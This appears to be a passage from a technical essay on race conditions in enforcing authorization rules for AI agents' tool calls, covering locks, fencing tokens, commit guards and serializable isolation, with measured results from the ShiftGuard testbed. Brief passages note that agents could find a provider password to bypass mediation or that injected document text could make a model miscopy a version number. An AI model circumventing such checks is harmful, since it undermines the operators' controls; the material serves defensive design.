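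Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) prove the general result in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. An invariant is a condition that every state of the database must satisfy. Transactions are invariant confluent if, whenever two copies of a valid database each process some of them and remain valid, merging the copies also produces a valid state. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can maintain the invariant, answer every request and bring its copies back together without coordination if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent. Confluence is sufficient because each copy can check its own transactions and merging keeps the state valid. The proof that it is necessary uses the same kind of argument as the one about the two decision points. Informally, they describe the requirement as commit decisions being composable.

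In this model, a copy is the view of the data that a transaction works with, so two threads on one server with separate snapshots have separate copies. Coordination includes anything that makes one transaction's progress depend on work done for another, such as waiting for a lock or passing a check against other transactions. On a single server, a lock that the two calls take in turn therefore provides the coordination the theorem requires, and the company doesn't need a network protocol.

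The argument also shows what the company's alternatives are, because it can give up any of the five statements:

- Giving up statement 1 or 2 means deciding in advance that the purchasing agent may never do one of the two things. This is static separation of duty, which needs no coordination.
- Giving up statement 3 means tolerating some violations.
- Giving up statement 4 means coordinating, or refusing requests whenever a decision point can't reach the others.
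- Giving up statement 5 means undoing one of the two actions later, which presupposes that the company can get its money back.

Deciding in advance where calls go can also let a decision point establish that something has not happened. If all calls concerning V17 go to the same decision point, no other could have allowed a payment to V17, so an empty history there means that there has been none. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows formally that if the nodes of a distributed system can determine on their own that a fact is absent, they can perform some computations without coordination that would otherwise need it. V17's decision point must still process simultaneous calls one at a time.

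### Rules that require a past event

The rule in run 8 allows an action if some other action has not happened. Many authorization rules instead allow an action if some other action has happened. *Concurrent History-based Usage Control Policies*, by Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues, describes a company in which a legal and a scientific representative must both validate a manager's documents before employees may view them. The two validations can happen in any order or in parallel.

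Suppose a decision point has an old copy $H$ of the history, and the current history is $H'$. If the history only ever grows, everything in $H$ is also in $H'$. For the two kinds of rule, this means:

- Presence: if the old copy contains both validations, so does the current history, and an allow is correct. If the old copy lacks one, the current history may have it, so a denial may be wrong.
- Absence: if the old copy contains the conflicting action, so does the current history, and a denial is correct. If the old copy lacks it, the current history may have it, so an allow may be wrong.

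An old copy therefore makes a presence rule too strict, so an employee has to try again a little later. It also makes an absence rule too lenient, so the company may lose money.

This contrast illustrates a broader principle called CALM, "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program is monotone if new input can add to its output but never invalidate earlier output. According to *Keeping CALM* (2019), monotone programs give consistent results without coordination, while non-monotone programs need it. The set of documents that employees may view is monotone because each new validation can only add to it. A change of bank details removes a vendor from the set that the purchasing agent may pay, so that set is non-monotone. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) uses the example of garbage collection, the automatic release of memory. A distributed system may release memory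 only if nothing refers to it, and a new reference can make that condition false.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains the same boundary in terms of possibilities and shows that invariant confluence fits into the same framework. A decision is fateful if it rules out a possibility that none of the remaining ones covers, and only fateful decisions require coordination. Allowing the payment to V17 on an empty history is fateful because it rules out allowing the change. Allowing someone to view a validated document rules out nothing, so it needs no coordination.

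Presence rules can still need coordination, because a wrong denial violates policy-state serializability. If both validations were complete before an employee asked to view the document, they must come before the request in the order, which respects real time, so the only correct answer is to allow it. Bailis and colleagues' criterion permits the denial, since it leaves the database in a valid state. A company can therefore enforce a presence rule without coordination if it only wants to prevent forbidden actions, but it needs coordination if it also wants every denial to be correct.

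Hellerstein's example of an election suggests a way around this. Three people vote for candidate a or b, and a majority wins. When one vote for each has come in, the registrar can safely announce that there is no winner yet, because any later result only adds to that announcement. But if "no winner" is a final result, the registrar has to close the polls before announcing it, which settles the outcome. In the same way, a decision point that has no record of a validation can reply "not validated yet" without checking elsewhere. Before issuing a final denial, it would have to check that no validation exists anywhere. An AI agent might wait and try again after the first reply but look for another approach after the second.

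### Counts, time windows and revocation

Real rules often combine presence and absence, and it takes some care to tell which one an old history would affect. Bailis and colleagues have classified common database constraints by whether they need coordination, and several have close counterparts among authorization rules:

| Database constraint and operation | Comparable authorization rule | Needs coordination? |
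|---|---|---|
| A record must refer to an existing record; insertions only | A payment needs an approval, and approvals are permanent | no |
| The same, with deletions | A payment needs an approval, and managers can withdraw approvals | yes |
| A counter must stay above a minimum; increases only | A payment needs at least two approvals | no |
| A counter must stay below a maximum; increases | A team may not exceed its budget | yes |
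| Values must be unique; the user picks the value | Only one agent may claim a given purchase order | yes |
| Values must be unique; the system picks any free value | Each approval gets its own number | no |

In the last row, each server can assign numbers from its own range. The conflict-of-duty rule resembles the second-to-last row. If the history had a single entry for each principal and vendor, recording which of the two duties the principal has taken on, the rule would require that entry to be unique. Two decision points could each create one, just as two servers in an example by Bailis and colleagues give Stan and Mary the same employee number.

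Rules based on **counts** can be presence or absence rules. A minimum number of approvals is a presence rule, because an old history can only contain too few. A spending limit is an absence rule, because it allows a transfer only if not too many others have happened. It tolerates more simultaneous actions than the rule in run 8. If a team has spent 2 of its 10 credits, two simultaneous transfers of 1 credit each stay within the limit. The limit still requires coordination, because a decision point's history doesn't show how many other transfers are under way. Dividing the remaining credits among the decision points in advance would let each spend its share independently. A conflict-of-duty rule can't be divided this way, because a single action of one kind is enough to forbid the other.

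With **time windows**, the history a rule reads can shrink as well as grow, because entries drop out as they age. If the purchasing agent changes V17's bank details at 9:00 on 1 March, the change stops blocking payments at 9:00 on 31 March. This needs no coordination, because each decision point can work out the expiry from the date in the entry, but it does need a reliable clock. A fast clock makes the company's rule too lenient by dropping the change too early. A slow clock does the same to a rule that requires a vendor check within the last 30 days, by accepting a check that has expired. Peng therefore takes the time from the system that maintains the history, not the caller, and uses a fresh time if a call has had to wait. The company could also add a day to its own window to cover clock errors. None of this affects the race in run 8, because the two calls are milliseconds apart, well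 within any window.

**Revocation** turns a presence rule into a mixed one, because an approval must exist and nobody may have withdrawn it. Suppose a manager withdraws an approval on one server while an agent uses it to release a payment through another. If the rule requires every payment on record to have an approval that is still valid, the two actions are incompatible, as in the second row of the table. If the approval only has to be valid at the time of the payment, the outcome is acceptable as long as the two actions overlapped, because the payment can then be ordered before the withdrawal.

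The second version still needs coordination for payments made after the withdrawal. If the withdrawal was complete on Monday and a server with an old copy allows the payment on Tuesday, the system cannot treat the payment as having come first. Each server would have to know that its copy is up to date, and Bailis and colleagues note that no system can guarantee this without coordination. Martinelli and colleagues go further and require permission to last throughout an action. In their example of a company, if the manager takes an employee off a project while the employee is viewing one of its documents, the system has to interrupt the viewing.

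A small edit to a rule can therefore change whether it needs coordination. For example, a company might safely let its decision points check for approvals independently, then create a race by adding a button for withdrawing approvals, even though the code that makes the check hasn't changed. Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only the invariants that people have stated. They recommend serializable transactions or another more conservative method to anyone who can't be sure that their list of invariants is correct and complete.

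## Locking the history while a decision is made

The check-to-record gap does no harm if no conflicting call can read the history while the gap is open. A lock can ensure this, because only one caller can hold it at a time and any other caller has to wait until the holder releases it. Programmers call this mutual exclusion.

### One lock for the whole history

The simplest version puts the whole program from the first section inside a single lock:

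```
with lock("history"):
    past = history.read(principal, vendor, days=30)
    decision = decision_point.check(call, past)
    if decision == "allow":
        run_tool(call)
        history.add(principal, call, vendor)
```

The program acquires the lock before it reads the history and releases it after the last line. In the earlier schedule, where a decision takes 5 ms and a tool takes 400 ms, 8a's call holds the lock from 0 to 405 ms. 8b's call arrives at 120 ms and waits 285 ms. It then reads a history that contains the change, and the decision point denies the payment at 410 ms.

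The lock has to cover the read as well as the write. If it covered only the write, both calls could read an empty history and then take turns writing to it. Releasing the lock before the tool runs also lets another call read an outdated history, unless the program has already recorded the action. Recording the action first means holding the lock for only about 5 ms, but the program then needs a way to remove the entry if the tool fails, which a reservation provides.

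Peng describes a global lock as correct but overbroad, because unrelated calls still wait for each other. If every allowed call holds the lock for 405 ms, the whole company can complete only about 2.5 calls per second, however many vendors it has. A payment that needs a manager's approval would either block all other work until she answers or have to release the lock and be checked again later.

### One lock per scope

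The alternative is to have many locks, each with a key that names one scope:

```
keys = scopes_of(call)    # run 8: {("purchasing-agent", "V17")}
with locks(keys):
    # read, decide, run the tool and record, as before
```

A payment to V18 uses a different key, so it can go ahead while the agent is changing V17's bank details. The code is hardly longer than before, but `scopes_of` is the difficult part.

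Conflicting calls must use the same lock, so its key has to combine the accountable principal and the vendor that the rule connects. If each tool locked only the record it changes, `change_bank_details(V17)` would lock the bank-details record and `release_payment(V17)` would lock the payment record. Each call would get its lock immediately, read an empty history and pass the check.

Other keys would have these results:

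| Key | Do the two calls in run 8 meet? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | yes | Safe, but all calls wait for each other |
| Principal | yes | Safe, but the agent can handle only one vendor at a time |
| Vendor | yes | Safe, but other principals' calls about V17 also wait |
| Principal and vendor | yes | Safe, with little unnecessary waiting |
| Principal, vendor and action | no | Race |
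| Sub-agent and vendor | no | Race |
| Run and vendor | yes | Safe within run 8, but a race between runs 8 and 9 |

Even the key in the fourth row causes some unnecessary waiting, since two payments to V17 take turns although the rule allows both.

If *K*(*i*) is the set of keys that call *i* acquires, the requirement is

$$i \text{ and } j \text{ can conflict} \;\Rightarrow\; K(i) \cap K(j) \neq \emptyset.$$

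Merging two keys into one can only add overlaps between these sets, so a key that is too broad is safe but slow. A key that is too narrow breaks the guarantee, because splitting a key can remove the only overlap between two conflicting calls. That overlap is also lost if one tool identifies the supplier as V17 and another uses its tax number, so the names in the keys must be standardized before the software looks up the lock.

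### Rules that span several vendors or principals

Other rules connect different things, so they need different keys:

| Rule | Key |
|---|---|
| Nobody may change bank details for one company in a corporate group and pay another company in it | Principal and group |
| An analyst may not see the files of two competitors (Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall) | Analyst and conflict-of-interest class |
| Either alice or bob may read a file, but not both | File |
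| A team may not exceed its daily budget | Team |

In the second row, a key made of the analyst and the company would be too narrow, because Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B would have separate locks. In the third, including the user in the key would give alice and bob separate locks. In both cases, the added detail would remove the protection.

One call can need several keys. A payment may fall under both the conflict-of-duty rule and a team budget, and a batch payment to forty vendors needs forty keys for the conflict-of-duty rule alone. A call may also need a key for a rule that does not restrict it. For example, if the company forbade only paying after a change, a change would still have to take the lock, because a payment might be in the middle of its check.

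Lock software doesn't automatically connect broad and narrow keys either. Suppose a second rule, keyed on the agent alone, limits the purchasing agent to three changes of bank details per day across all vendors. The software treats `("purchasing-agent")` and `("purchasing-agent", "V17")` as two different names. A change for V17 must therefore acquire both locks. Otherwise, it could run at the same time as a change for V18, and both could count as the day's third.

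### Deriving the keys from the rules

With dozens of rules, choosing keys by hand becomes error-prone. Janicke and colleagues, whose paper contains the example of alice and bob, proposed static analysis, which means examining the rules before any request arrives. It identifies dependencies between rules, so that the system can enforce independent ones concurrently. Applied to run 8, the idea works like this:

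1. For each action, list the kinds of records that its rules read and that its effect writes.
2. Link two actions if one writes something that the other's rules read.
3. Make linked actions take turns, and let all others run concurrently.

This links the change and the payment. Updating a vendor's phone number is linked to neither, so it never has to wait. But an analysis based only on kinds of records would also link a change for V17 to a payment for V18, because the analysis runs before anyone has named a vendor. Recognizing that these two are unrelated requires the arguments of the actual calls.

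MasuGate combines both stages, using what Peng calls provider contracts. The provider is the trusted software that stores the records and carries out the effects. Its contracts declare which scopes each readable fact and each effect involves. Peng's example is a contract for team budgets. A simplified equivalent for run 8 would be:

```
view past_actions(principal, vendor)
    scopes { duty:{principal}:{vendor} }

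effect change_bank_details(principal, vendor)
    writes vendor:{vendor}, duty:{principal}:{vendor}

effect release_payment(principal, vendor)
    reads  vendor:{vendor}
    writes duty:{principal}:{vendor}
```

A view is a fact that rules may read. When someone adds a rule, MasuGate's compiler records every view that the rule might use. When a call arrives, the software fills in the arguments, such as the principal and V17, and the provider's code returns the names of the scopes. MasuGate then locks the union of everything the call touches:

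$$R^P \cup R^E \cup W^E \subseteq \text{scopes},$$

where $R^P$ is what the rules read, and $R^E$ and $W^E$ are what the effect reads and writes. It also locks a scope for the request's idempotency key, so two copies of the same request cannot run side by side.

For the payment, the union contains `duty:purchasing-agent:V17` and `vendor:V17`. It includes the vendor scope because the payment tool reads the account number, which another principal might be changing. The two calls in run 8 would share the vendor scope even without the duty scope, but only because the payment tool reads the vendor record. If the tool received the account number as an argument, the calls would share only the duty scope.

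MasuGate's policy language excludes loops, calls to arbitrary code, and views inside other views, so that the compiler can list everything a rule might read. A nested view could look up V17's parent company and then read the payments to that company. The right key to lock would then depend on who the parent company is, which might change before the software acquired the lock.

MasuGate refuses to deploy a contract that doesn't say how to find the scopes, but if a contract leaves out one necessary scope, MasuGate locks the others and the race returns without warning. Peng argues that the contracts, which are trusted code, at least change less often than the rules, and tested this with five typical changes, such as adding a limit per agent or extending a time window from 24 hours to 7 days. MasuGate needed 18 changed lines in the rules and 4 in trusted code, while a hand-written version needed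 22, all in trusted code. The contracts therefore saved no editing, but they moved most of it into the rules, which a reviewer can read more easily. The designers wrote both versions, and the programs were very small.

### Row locks and advisory locks

MasuGate's prototype uses PostgreSQL, which has several kinds of locks. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a query that ends in `FOR UPDATE` locks the rows it returns until the transaction ends. Other transactions have to wait before they can change or lock those rows, but an ordinary query of the history could still read them without waiting. In run 8, even a `FOR UPDATE` query would find no rows to lock.

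The previous section's row for each principal and vendor can serve as the lock instead. Each call locks this row before reading the history. The row has to exist before the first call needs it, and updating it is safer than only locking it. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* warns that once the transaction holding the lock commits, a waiting transaction proceeds unless the first one updated the row.

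`LOCK TABLE` locks a whole table, including rows that nobody has inserted yet, so it amounts to a global lock. In `SHARE` mode, it blocks other transactions' writes, but two transactions can hold it at once. Both calls in run 8 could take the lock and read the empty history, and then neither could write until the other finished. PostgreSQL would have to abort one of them. The stricter `SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE` mode allows only one holder at a time and still lets other transactions read.

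For scopes that don't correspond to a row, PostgreSQL provides advisory locks, which are numbers whose meaning the application defines. MasuGate first acquires locks within its own process and then advisory locks in the database, where the same session evaluates the rules, applies the effect and writes the records. The core of such a transaction is short:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_advisory_xact_lock(key('purchasing-agent:V17'));
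-- read the history, decide, apply the effect, record it
COMMIT;
```

Here `key` stands for a function that turns a name into a number. If it gives two scopes the same number, the only effect is some unnecessary waiting. Giving one scope two different keys is worse, because calls that should wait for each other won't. CedarDB's *Reference*, the manual of a database with PostgreSQL-compatible functions, explains that a key can be one 64-bit number or a pair of 32-bit numbers, and that the two forms never conflict. If the payment tool uses one form and the bank-details tool uses the other, their calls won't wait for each other.

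The lock above belongs to the transaction, so the database releases it when the transaction ends. PostgreSQL also has session-level advisory locks, which remain in place even if the transaction that took them rolls back. If a program returns its database connection to a pool without releasing the lock, V17 may stay locked for a long time. A session that holds a lock can also acquire it again immediately, so if 8a's and 8b's calls shared one connection, both could acquire the same session-level lock.

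The isolation level can also make the lock ineffective. Under PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read level, a transaction keeps the snapshot from the start of its first query. A program requests an advisory lock with a `SELECT`, which counts as a query, so 8b's transaction would take its snapshot at 120 ms, wait for the lock until 405 ms, and then read the history as it was at 120 ms, without the change. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends either using Read Committed, where each statement sees the latest committed data, or acquiring the locks before the first query.

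### Deadlock

Calls that need more than one key can block each other permanently. Suppose one batch payment locks V17 and then needs V18, while another locks V18 and then needs V17. Neither can continue. PostgreSQL detects such a deadlock and aborts one of the transactions, but which one is hard to predict. Aborting undoes changes in the database but doesn't reverse a payment already sent through a bank's system, so a call should acquire all its locks before it runs any tool.

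PostgreSQL's main advice is to acquire locks in a consistent order. If every call sorts its keys first, a call waits only for a key that comes later in the order than any it holds. A circle of waiting calls is then impossible, because each key would have to come later than the one before it, and the first later than the last. The program should sort the final numbers rather than the names, because two names can share a number. It also needs to know all the keys in advance, which MasuGate's contracts supply. CedarDB's manual lists another strategy, wait-die. In its textbook form, a transaction may wait only for a younger one and aborts if the holder is older, which also makes a circle impossible.

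Agents can create a deadlock that the database can't detect. For example, a tool called `settle_vendor(V17)` might hold the lock for V17 while it starts a sub-agent and waits for the result. If the sub-agent then calls `release_payment(V17)`, it waits for the lock while the tool waits for the sub-agent. Only the first of these waits is visible to the database, so PostgreSQL lets it continue indefinitely. A time limit on waiting would end the deadlock, but it is better not to hold a lock while starting other agents.

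### Crashes, leases and fencing tokens

If a program crashes while it holds a PostgreSQL lock, the database releases the lock when the session ends. If the history and the vendor records are in the same database, it also rolls back the unfinished transaction, so the two still match. But if the vendor records are in another system, 8a's program might crash after changing the bank details and before recording the change in the history. 8b's call would then acquire the lock, read an empty history and pay V17.

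Programs on several machines often use a separate lock service, such as etcd, which stores small amounts of shared data, or Google's Chubby. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Chubby. A lock service can't always distinguish a crashed remote holder from a slow one, so it usually grants a lease, a lock that expires unless the holder renews it. Without an expiry time, a crashed program could keep V17 locked forever.

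A lease can expire while its holder is still working. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that acquires a lease and then freezes while its runtime cleans up memory, which has occasionally taken several minutes. The lease expires, another program acquires it, and then the first one resumes and writes as if it still held the lease. Checking the lease just before writing does not help, since the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

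Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lock. The first program gets 33 and the second gets 34, and each sends its number with its write. Once the storage server has processed a write with 34, it rejects the late write with 33. The storage server has to do this check because the program that lost its lease hasn't detected the loss.

In run 8, the two calls write to different places, which makes fencing harder. Suppose 8a's call gets token 33 and passes its check, but then its program freezes and the lease expires. 8b's call gets token 34, reads a history that is still empty, and releases the payment. When 8a's program resumes, it sends the change of bank details with token 33. The vendor system accepts the change because only the payment system has received token 34.

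To prevent this, each new holder could register its token with both systems before reading the history. The vendor system would then reject token 33. But it might have accepted the change just before the registration, when the history did not yet include it, so each system would also have to apply and record each effect in one atomic step. If all the records are in one database, it is simpler to store the latest token in the row for the principal and vendor, and have every transaction lock that row and check the token before it writes.

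Several lock services provide numbers that can serve as fencing tokens. According to *Google Chubby Lock Service* (2021), a summary of the system, the holder of a Chubby lock can request a sequencer, a string that includes the lock's name and generation number. If a holder fails, Chubby also keeps the lock unavailable for a period called the lock-delay to give late writes time to arrive, but a write can take longer than the delay.

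Jepsen, which tests distributed databases for consistency errors, found no problem with etcd's transactions but called its locks "fundamentally unsafe" (*etcd 3.4.3*, 2020) because they can't guarantee mutual exclusion when messages may take arbitrarily long. A bug, since fixed, had made this worse. The etcd project responded that its locks are safe only for data within etcd itself, and only if transactions check the revision number, etcd's version of a fencing token. The project's example program on pkg.go.dev (2022) reproduces Kleppmann's scenario and the remedy.

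Kleppmann's article criticizes Redlock, a method for locking with several Redis database servers. Redlock generates no such increasing number. Its author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusion. He distinguishes locks that prevent wasted work, where an occasional failure does little harm, from locks that are needed for correctness. The lock in run 8 is needed for correctness.

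### Writes that bypass the lock

A lock blocks only programs that request it. According to the summary of Chubby, a program can access a file without holding its lock, even while another program holds it. PostgreSQL likewise relies on the application to use advisory locks correctly. Suppose a nightly script imports payments that the purchasing agent made through an older system. 8a's call acquires the lock for V17 and finds no payment in the history. The script then inserts one without requesting the lock, and the change goes ahead.

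A row lock would stop a script that tries to update the locked row, even if its programmer did not know about the rule. But this script inserts a new row, which no one has locked. The company could add a database trigger, a small program that runs on every insertion, to acquire the lock for that principal and vendor. The trigger would make the script wait for 8a's call to finish, but it would not prevent the violation, because the old system had already sent the money without checking the rule.

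This is why MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every relevant effect and change passes through it, a condition that Peng calls complete mediation. If other programs can write to the records that the rules use, the provider must make those programs follow the same contracts. MasuGate treats agents and their frameworks as untrusted callers, and it doesn't give them an "allow" that they could use later on their own. It returns a result only after it has applied or refused the effect.

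A company can enforce part of this through database permissions, by letting only the provider's account write to the history, the vendor records and the payments. The agents must not have that account's password. This matters most for agents that can run shell commands, because they might find the password in a configuration file. The company would also have to avoid giving the agents a login to the bank's website, because a payment released there bypasses the company's lock.

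## Checking again at the moment of commit

A lock makes calls wait even when they would not have collided. Optimistic control avoids this by leaving the history unlocked. The software reads the history and decides. A commit guard then tests whether the decision still holds, in the same atomic step that applies the effect. If the decision no longer holds, the step changes nothing and the software decides again.

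Optimistic control suits agents because they can take a long time between reading and acting. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes a refund and then waits for approval. They argue that keeping one database transaction open for that long is impractical.

### Three commit guards

The simplest guard tests a version number. Suppose the software read V17's record at version 11 before deciding to change the bank details:

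```
UPDATE vendors
SET account = :new_account, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'V17' AND version = 11;
```

If another program has changed the record since, no row matches and the database reports that it updated zero rows. The software then treats the attempt as aborted.

A predicate guard repeats the rule itself as a condition of the write. For the payment in run 8, it could look like this:

```
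INSERT INTO history (principal, vendor, action, at)
SELECT 'purchasing-agent', 'V17', 'payment', now()
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM history
    WHERE principal = 'purchasing-agent' AND vendor = 'V17'
      AND action = 'change'
      AND at > now() - interval '30 days');
```

This guard ignores changes irrelevant to the rule, such as a new phone number for V17. It still fails in run 8, as explained below.

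The last option leaves the test to the database:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL SERIALIZABLE;
-- read the history, decide, apply the effect, record it
COMMIT;
```

If the transaction conflicts with another one, the database aborts it with an error, and the program has to start again from `BEGIN`.

### How the database finds the conflict

PostgreSQL has offered a truly serializable level since version 9.1. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) describes how it works. In earlier versions, programs that requested the serializable level got snapshot isolation, which allows write skew.

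With serializable snapshot isolation, transactions still read from snapshots and never wait for each other's reads. The database also records what each transaction has read, including its search conditions. If one transaction searches for payments to V17 and an overlapping transaction inserts one, the database records an anti-dependency, which means the first must come before the second. It does so even though the row did not exist when the first transaction searched.

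As Fekete and colleagues proved, an anomaly requires two anti-dependencies in a row, $T_1 \to T_2 \to T_3$. When PostgreSQL finds this pattern and an anomaly is possible, it aborts one of the transactions. In run 8, $T_1$ and $T_3$ are the same transaction:

1. The transaction for the change searches for payments to V17 and finds none.
2. The transaction for the payment searches for changes to V17's bank details and finds none.
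3. The first transaction inserts its change. This row matches the payment's search, so the payment must come before the change.
4. The second transaction inserts its payment. This row matches the change's search, so the change must also come before the payment.
5. The pattern is complete, and PostgreSQL aborts one of the two.

Because the database aborts transactions when an anomaly is merely possible, it sometimes aborts harmless ones. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, one for transaction processing and one for a web application, performance was less than 7% lower at the serializable level than under snapshot isolation.

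"Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL" argues for serializable isolation mainly because it saves programmers' time. To write guards by hand, programmers have to compare each transaction with every other one that might run at the same time. The Wisconsin court system, where co-author Kevin Grittner worked, could not keep such an analysis up to date because it had hundreds of tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries. A company that keeps adding tools and rules for its agents would have the same difficulty.

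PostgreSQL, however, defaults to the weaker Read Committed level, and its conflict check covers only serializable transactions. If a developer leaves the payment tool at the default, the race returns. The tool must also wait until the transaction commits before contacting the bank, because aborting the transaction can't reverse a payment.

### What ShiftGuard measured

Zheng and colleagues compared these guards on PostgreSQL in their ShiftGuard testbed, which has sixteen operations, four each for job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access rights. They tested each operation with both harmful and harmless changes. For example, promoting a data snapshot requires that its validation has passed. In the harmful case, another program sets the validation to "failed" just before the promotion, which raises the record's version from 17 to 18. In one harmless case, the other program updates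 an audit field, which also raises the version to 18 but doesn't affect whether the promotion is safe. In another, it writes a note to a separate table, and the version stays at 17.

Each operation ran under eleven conditions: five with a harmful change, five with a harmless one, and one with no change. Each condition had twenty trials, for a total of 3,520 decisions per safeguard. Scripts proposed the actions, and the competing change arrived at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write if the safeguard left a gap there.

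| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked, harmless changes | Safe completions, all trials | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| One version number for the whole database (global epoch) | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| The record's version, held by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
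| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

Every safeguard that runs its test or takes its lock in the committing step prevented all the unsafe writes, so they differ mainly in how much legitimate work they block. The version guard's 80% figure reflects the test's design, in which four of the five harmless changes touched the record itself. A company's figure would depend on how often other programs make irrelevant edits to its vendor records.

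The row lock has the most safe completions because it makes the competing change wait until the agent has finished. The measure is also lenient because it counts any valid final state as a completion, even one the competing program produced.

Three of the guards were faster than an unguarded write, mainly because refusing a write is less work than making one. The predicate guard took a median of 0.13 ms to refuse a write and 0.24 ms to allow one despite a harmless change to the record. The serializable transaction took 0.68 ms, partly because it had to retry whenever the competing program changed the row. But an agent's model usually takes seconds to choose its next action, so a purchasing department would not notice any of these differences.

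Zheng and colleagues ran timed tests with sixteen competing programs, a 0.3-second pause between reading and writing, and mostly harmful changes. Under these conditions, 66.0% of unguarded writes were unsafe, while the guards in the commit step allowed no unsafe writes.

When the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. At 70%, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global epoch guard 3.5%. Median latencies at this load were 0.28 ms for the predicate guard, 0.42 ms for the row lock and 0.46 ms for the serializable transaction.

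The global epoch performed badly even when competing changes were rare. With one competing program and a pause of 0.05 seconds, at most about 1% of attempts met a competing change, but the guard blocked more than 90% of all attempts because unrelated setup work had raised the epoch number. A company that kept one version number for its whole history would have this problem constantly.

### Version numbers that pass through the model

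A version guard needs the version number that the agent based its decision on. One way to supply it is to show the model the number and have the model include it in its tool call. Zheng and colleagues tried this with 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B), and 4.9% of the decisions ended in an unsafe write.

The failures came from models that miscopied the version number. Suppose a model sees version 17 but writes 18 in its call. If a harmful change then raises the record to version 18, the guard compares 18 with 18 and allows the write. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-3B gave a wrong version in 36.5% of its proposals, and 14.8% of its decisions were unsafe. The Qwen and Gemma models, which copied the number more accurately, had unsafe rates of at most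 1.1%.

When the runtime (the software that executes the agent's tool calls) instead stored the version at the time of the read, none of the same proposals led to an unsafe write. Larger models would probably make fewer copying errors, but malicious text in a document could still cause a model to write a different number. The runtime should therefore hold the version, just as it should attach the accountable principal, because the model doesn't need to handle either.

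### When the other action is in a different row

ShiftGuard's predicate guard did so well partly because its conditions test the row being written. If another transaction is updating that row, PostgreSQL makes the write wait and then, at the default isolation level, tests the condition again on the new version of the row. In run 8, however, the condition concerns a row that the other call is about to insert.

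The `NOT EXISTS` guard shown earlier searches for that row in the data as they stood when the statement began. If 8a's transaction has inserted the change but not yet committed it, 8b's statement finds nothing and inserts the payment. Putting the check and the write in one statement therefore does not prevent the race.

Zheng and colleagues measured the same fault with an operation that deletes a file-like object, called an artifact, if nothing refers to it. The references are in another table. They ran each version of the guard 100 times per schedule:

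| Guard on the deletion | Unsafe deletions, reference already committed | Unsafe deletions, reference being added at the same time | Median latency without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the artifact's own row | 100% | 100% | 2.10 ms |
| The same, plus a search for references | 0% | 100% | 2.11 ms |
| Lock the artifact's row first, then search | 0% | 0% | 2.31 ms |

The last version works only because the program that adds references locks the same row. The two operations must have something in common, as the two calls in run 8 do.

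**A version counter per scope** provides this. It can be stored in the row for each principal and vendor that also served as a lock. Suppose the software reads the counter as 4 together with a history that contains no conflicting action. It then commits like this:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE duty_scope SET version = version + 1
WHERE principal = 'purchasing-agent' AND vendor = 'V17'
  AND version = 4;
-- if this updated no row: ROLLBACK and decide again
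-- otherwise apply the effect and add it to the history
COMMIT;
```

If both calls read version 4, 8a's update raises the version to 5. 8b's update waits for 8a's transaction to commit, finds version 5 and changes nothing. When the software tries again, it finds the change in the history, and the decision point denies the payment.

The software must read the counter and the history in the same snapshot. If it read the history first and the counter later, the counter might already include a change missing from the history. The safety proof by Lyu and colleagues requires that both be read in the same snapshot.

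The counter also makes two payments to V17 conflict, although the rule allows both. Santos-Grueiro observed this kind of conflict with five models, each of which put two writes to the same ticket into one message. Both writes had approval for version 7, but the first raised the version, so the guard refused the second in all five cases. If a purchasing agent releases two payments to V17 in one turn, the second could be refused for the same reason.

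Replacing the counter with the dates of the last change and the last payment avoids this. The payment then updates the row only if the rule allows it:

```
UPDATE duty_scope SET last_payment = now()
WHERE principal = 'purchasing-agent' AND vendor = 'V17'
  AND (last_change IS NULL
       OR last_change < now() - interval '30 days');
```

The change uses the same statement with the two facts swapped. Both facts are now in one row that every call updates, so a predicate guard is enough, and two payments can pass one after the other.

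**A uniqueness constraint** is the other repair. Ports and Grittner note that if a database can express a rule as a constraint, it enforces the rule at any isolation level. A table of duties with `UNIQUE (principal, vendor)` can hold only one entry for the purchasing agent and V17:

```
INSERT INTO duties (principal, vendor, duty, until)
VALUES ('purchasing-agent', 'V17', 'payment',
        now() + interval '30 days')
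ON CONFLICT (principal, vendor) DO UPDATE
SET duty = excluded.duty, until = excluded.until
WHERE duties.duty = excluded.duty OR duties.until < now();
```

If no entry exists, the statement creates one. If an entry for payments or an expired entry exists, the statement renews it. If a current entry for changes exists, the statement affects no row, and the software must refuse the payment. When 8a and 8b insert at the same time, the database makes one wait for the other. Unlike the counter, this method does not need an existing row, which makes it convenient for new vendors. As with the counter, the effect and the history entry must be in the same transaction.

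### Conditions that nobody declared

A predicate guard tests only the conditions that someone has written down. To show what this means, Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions did not cover:

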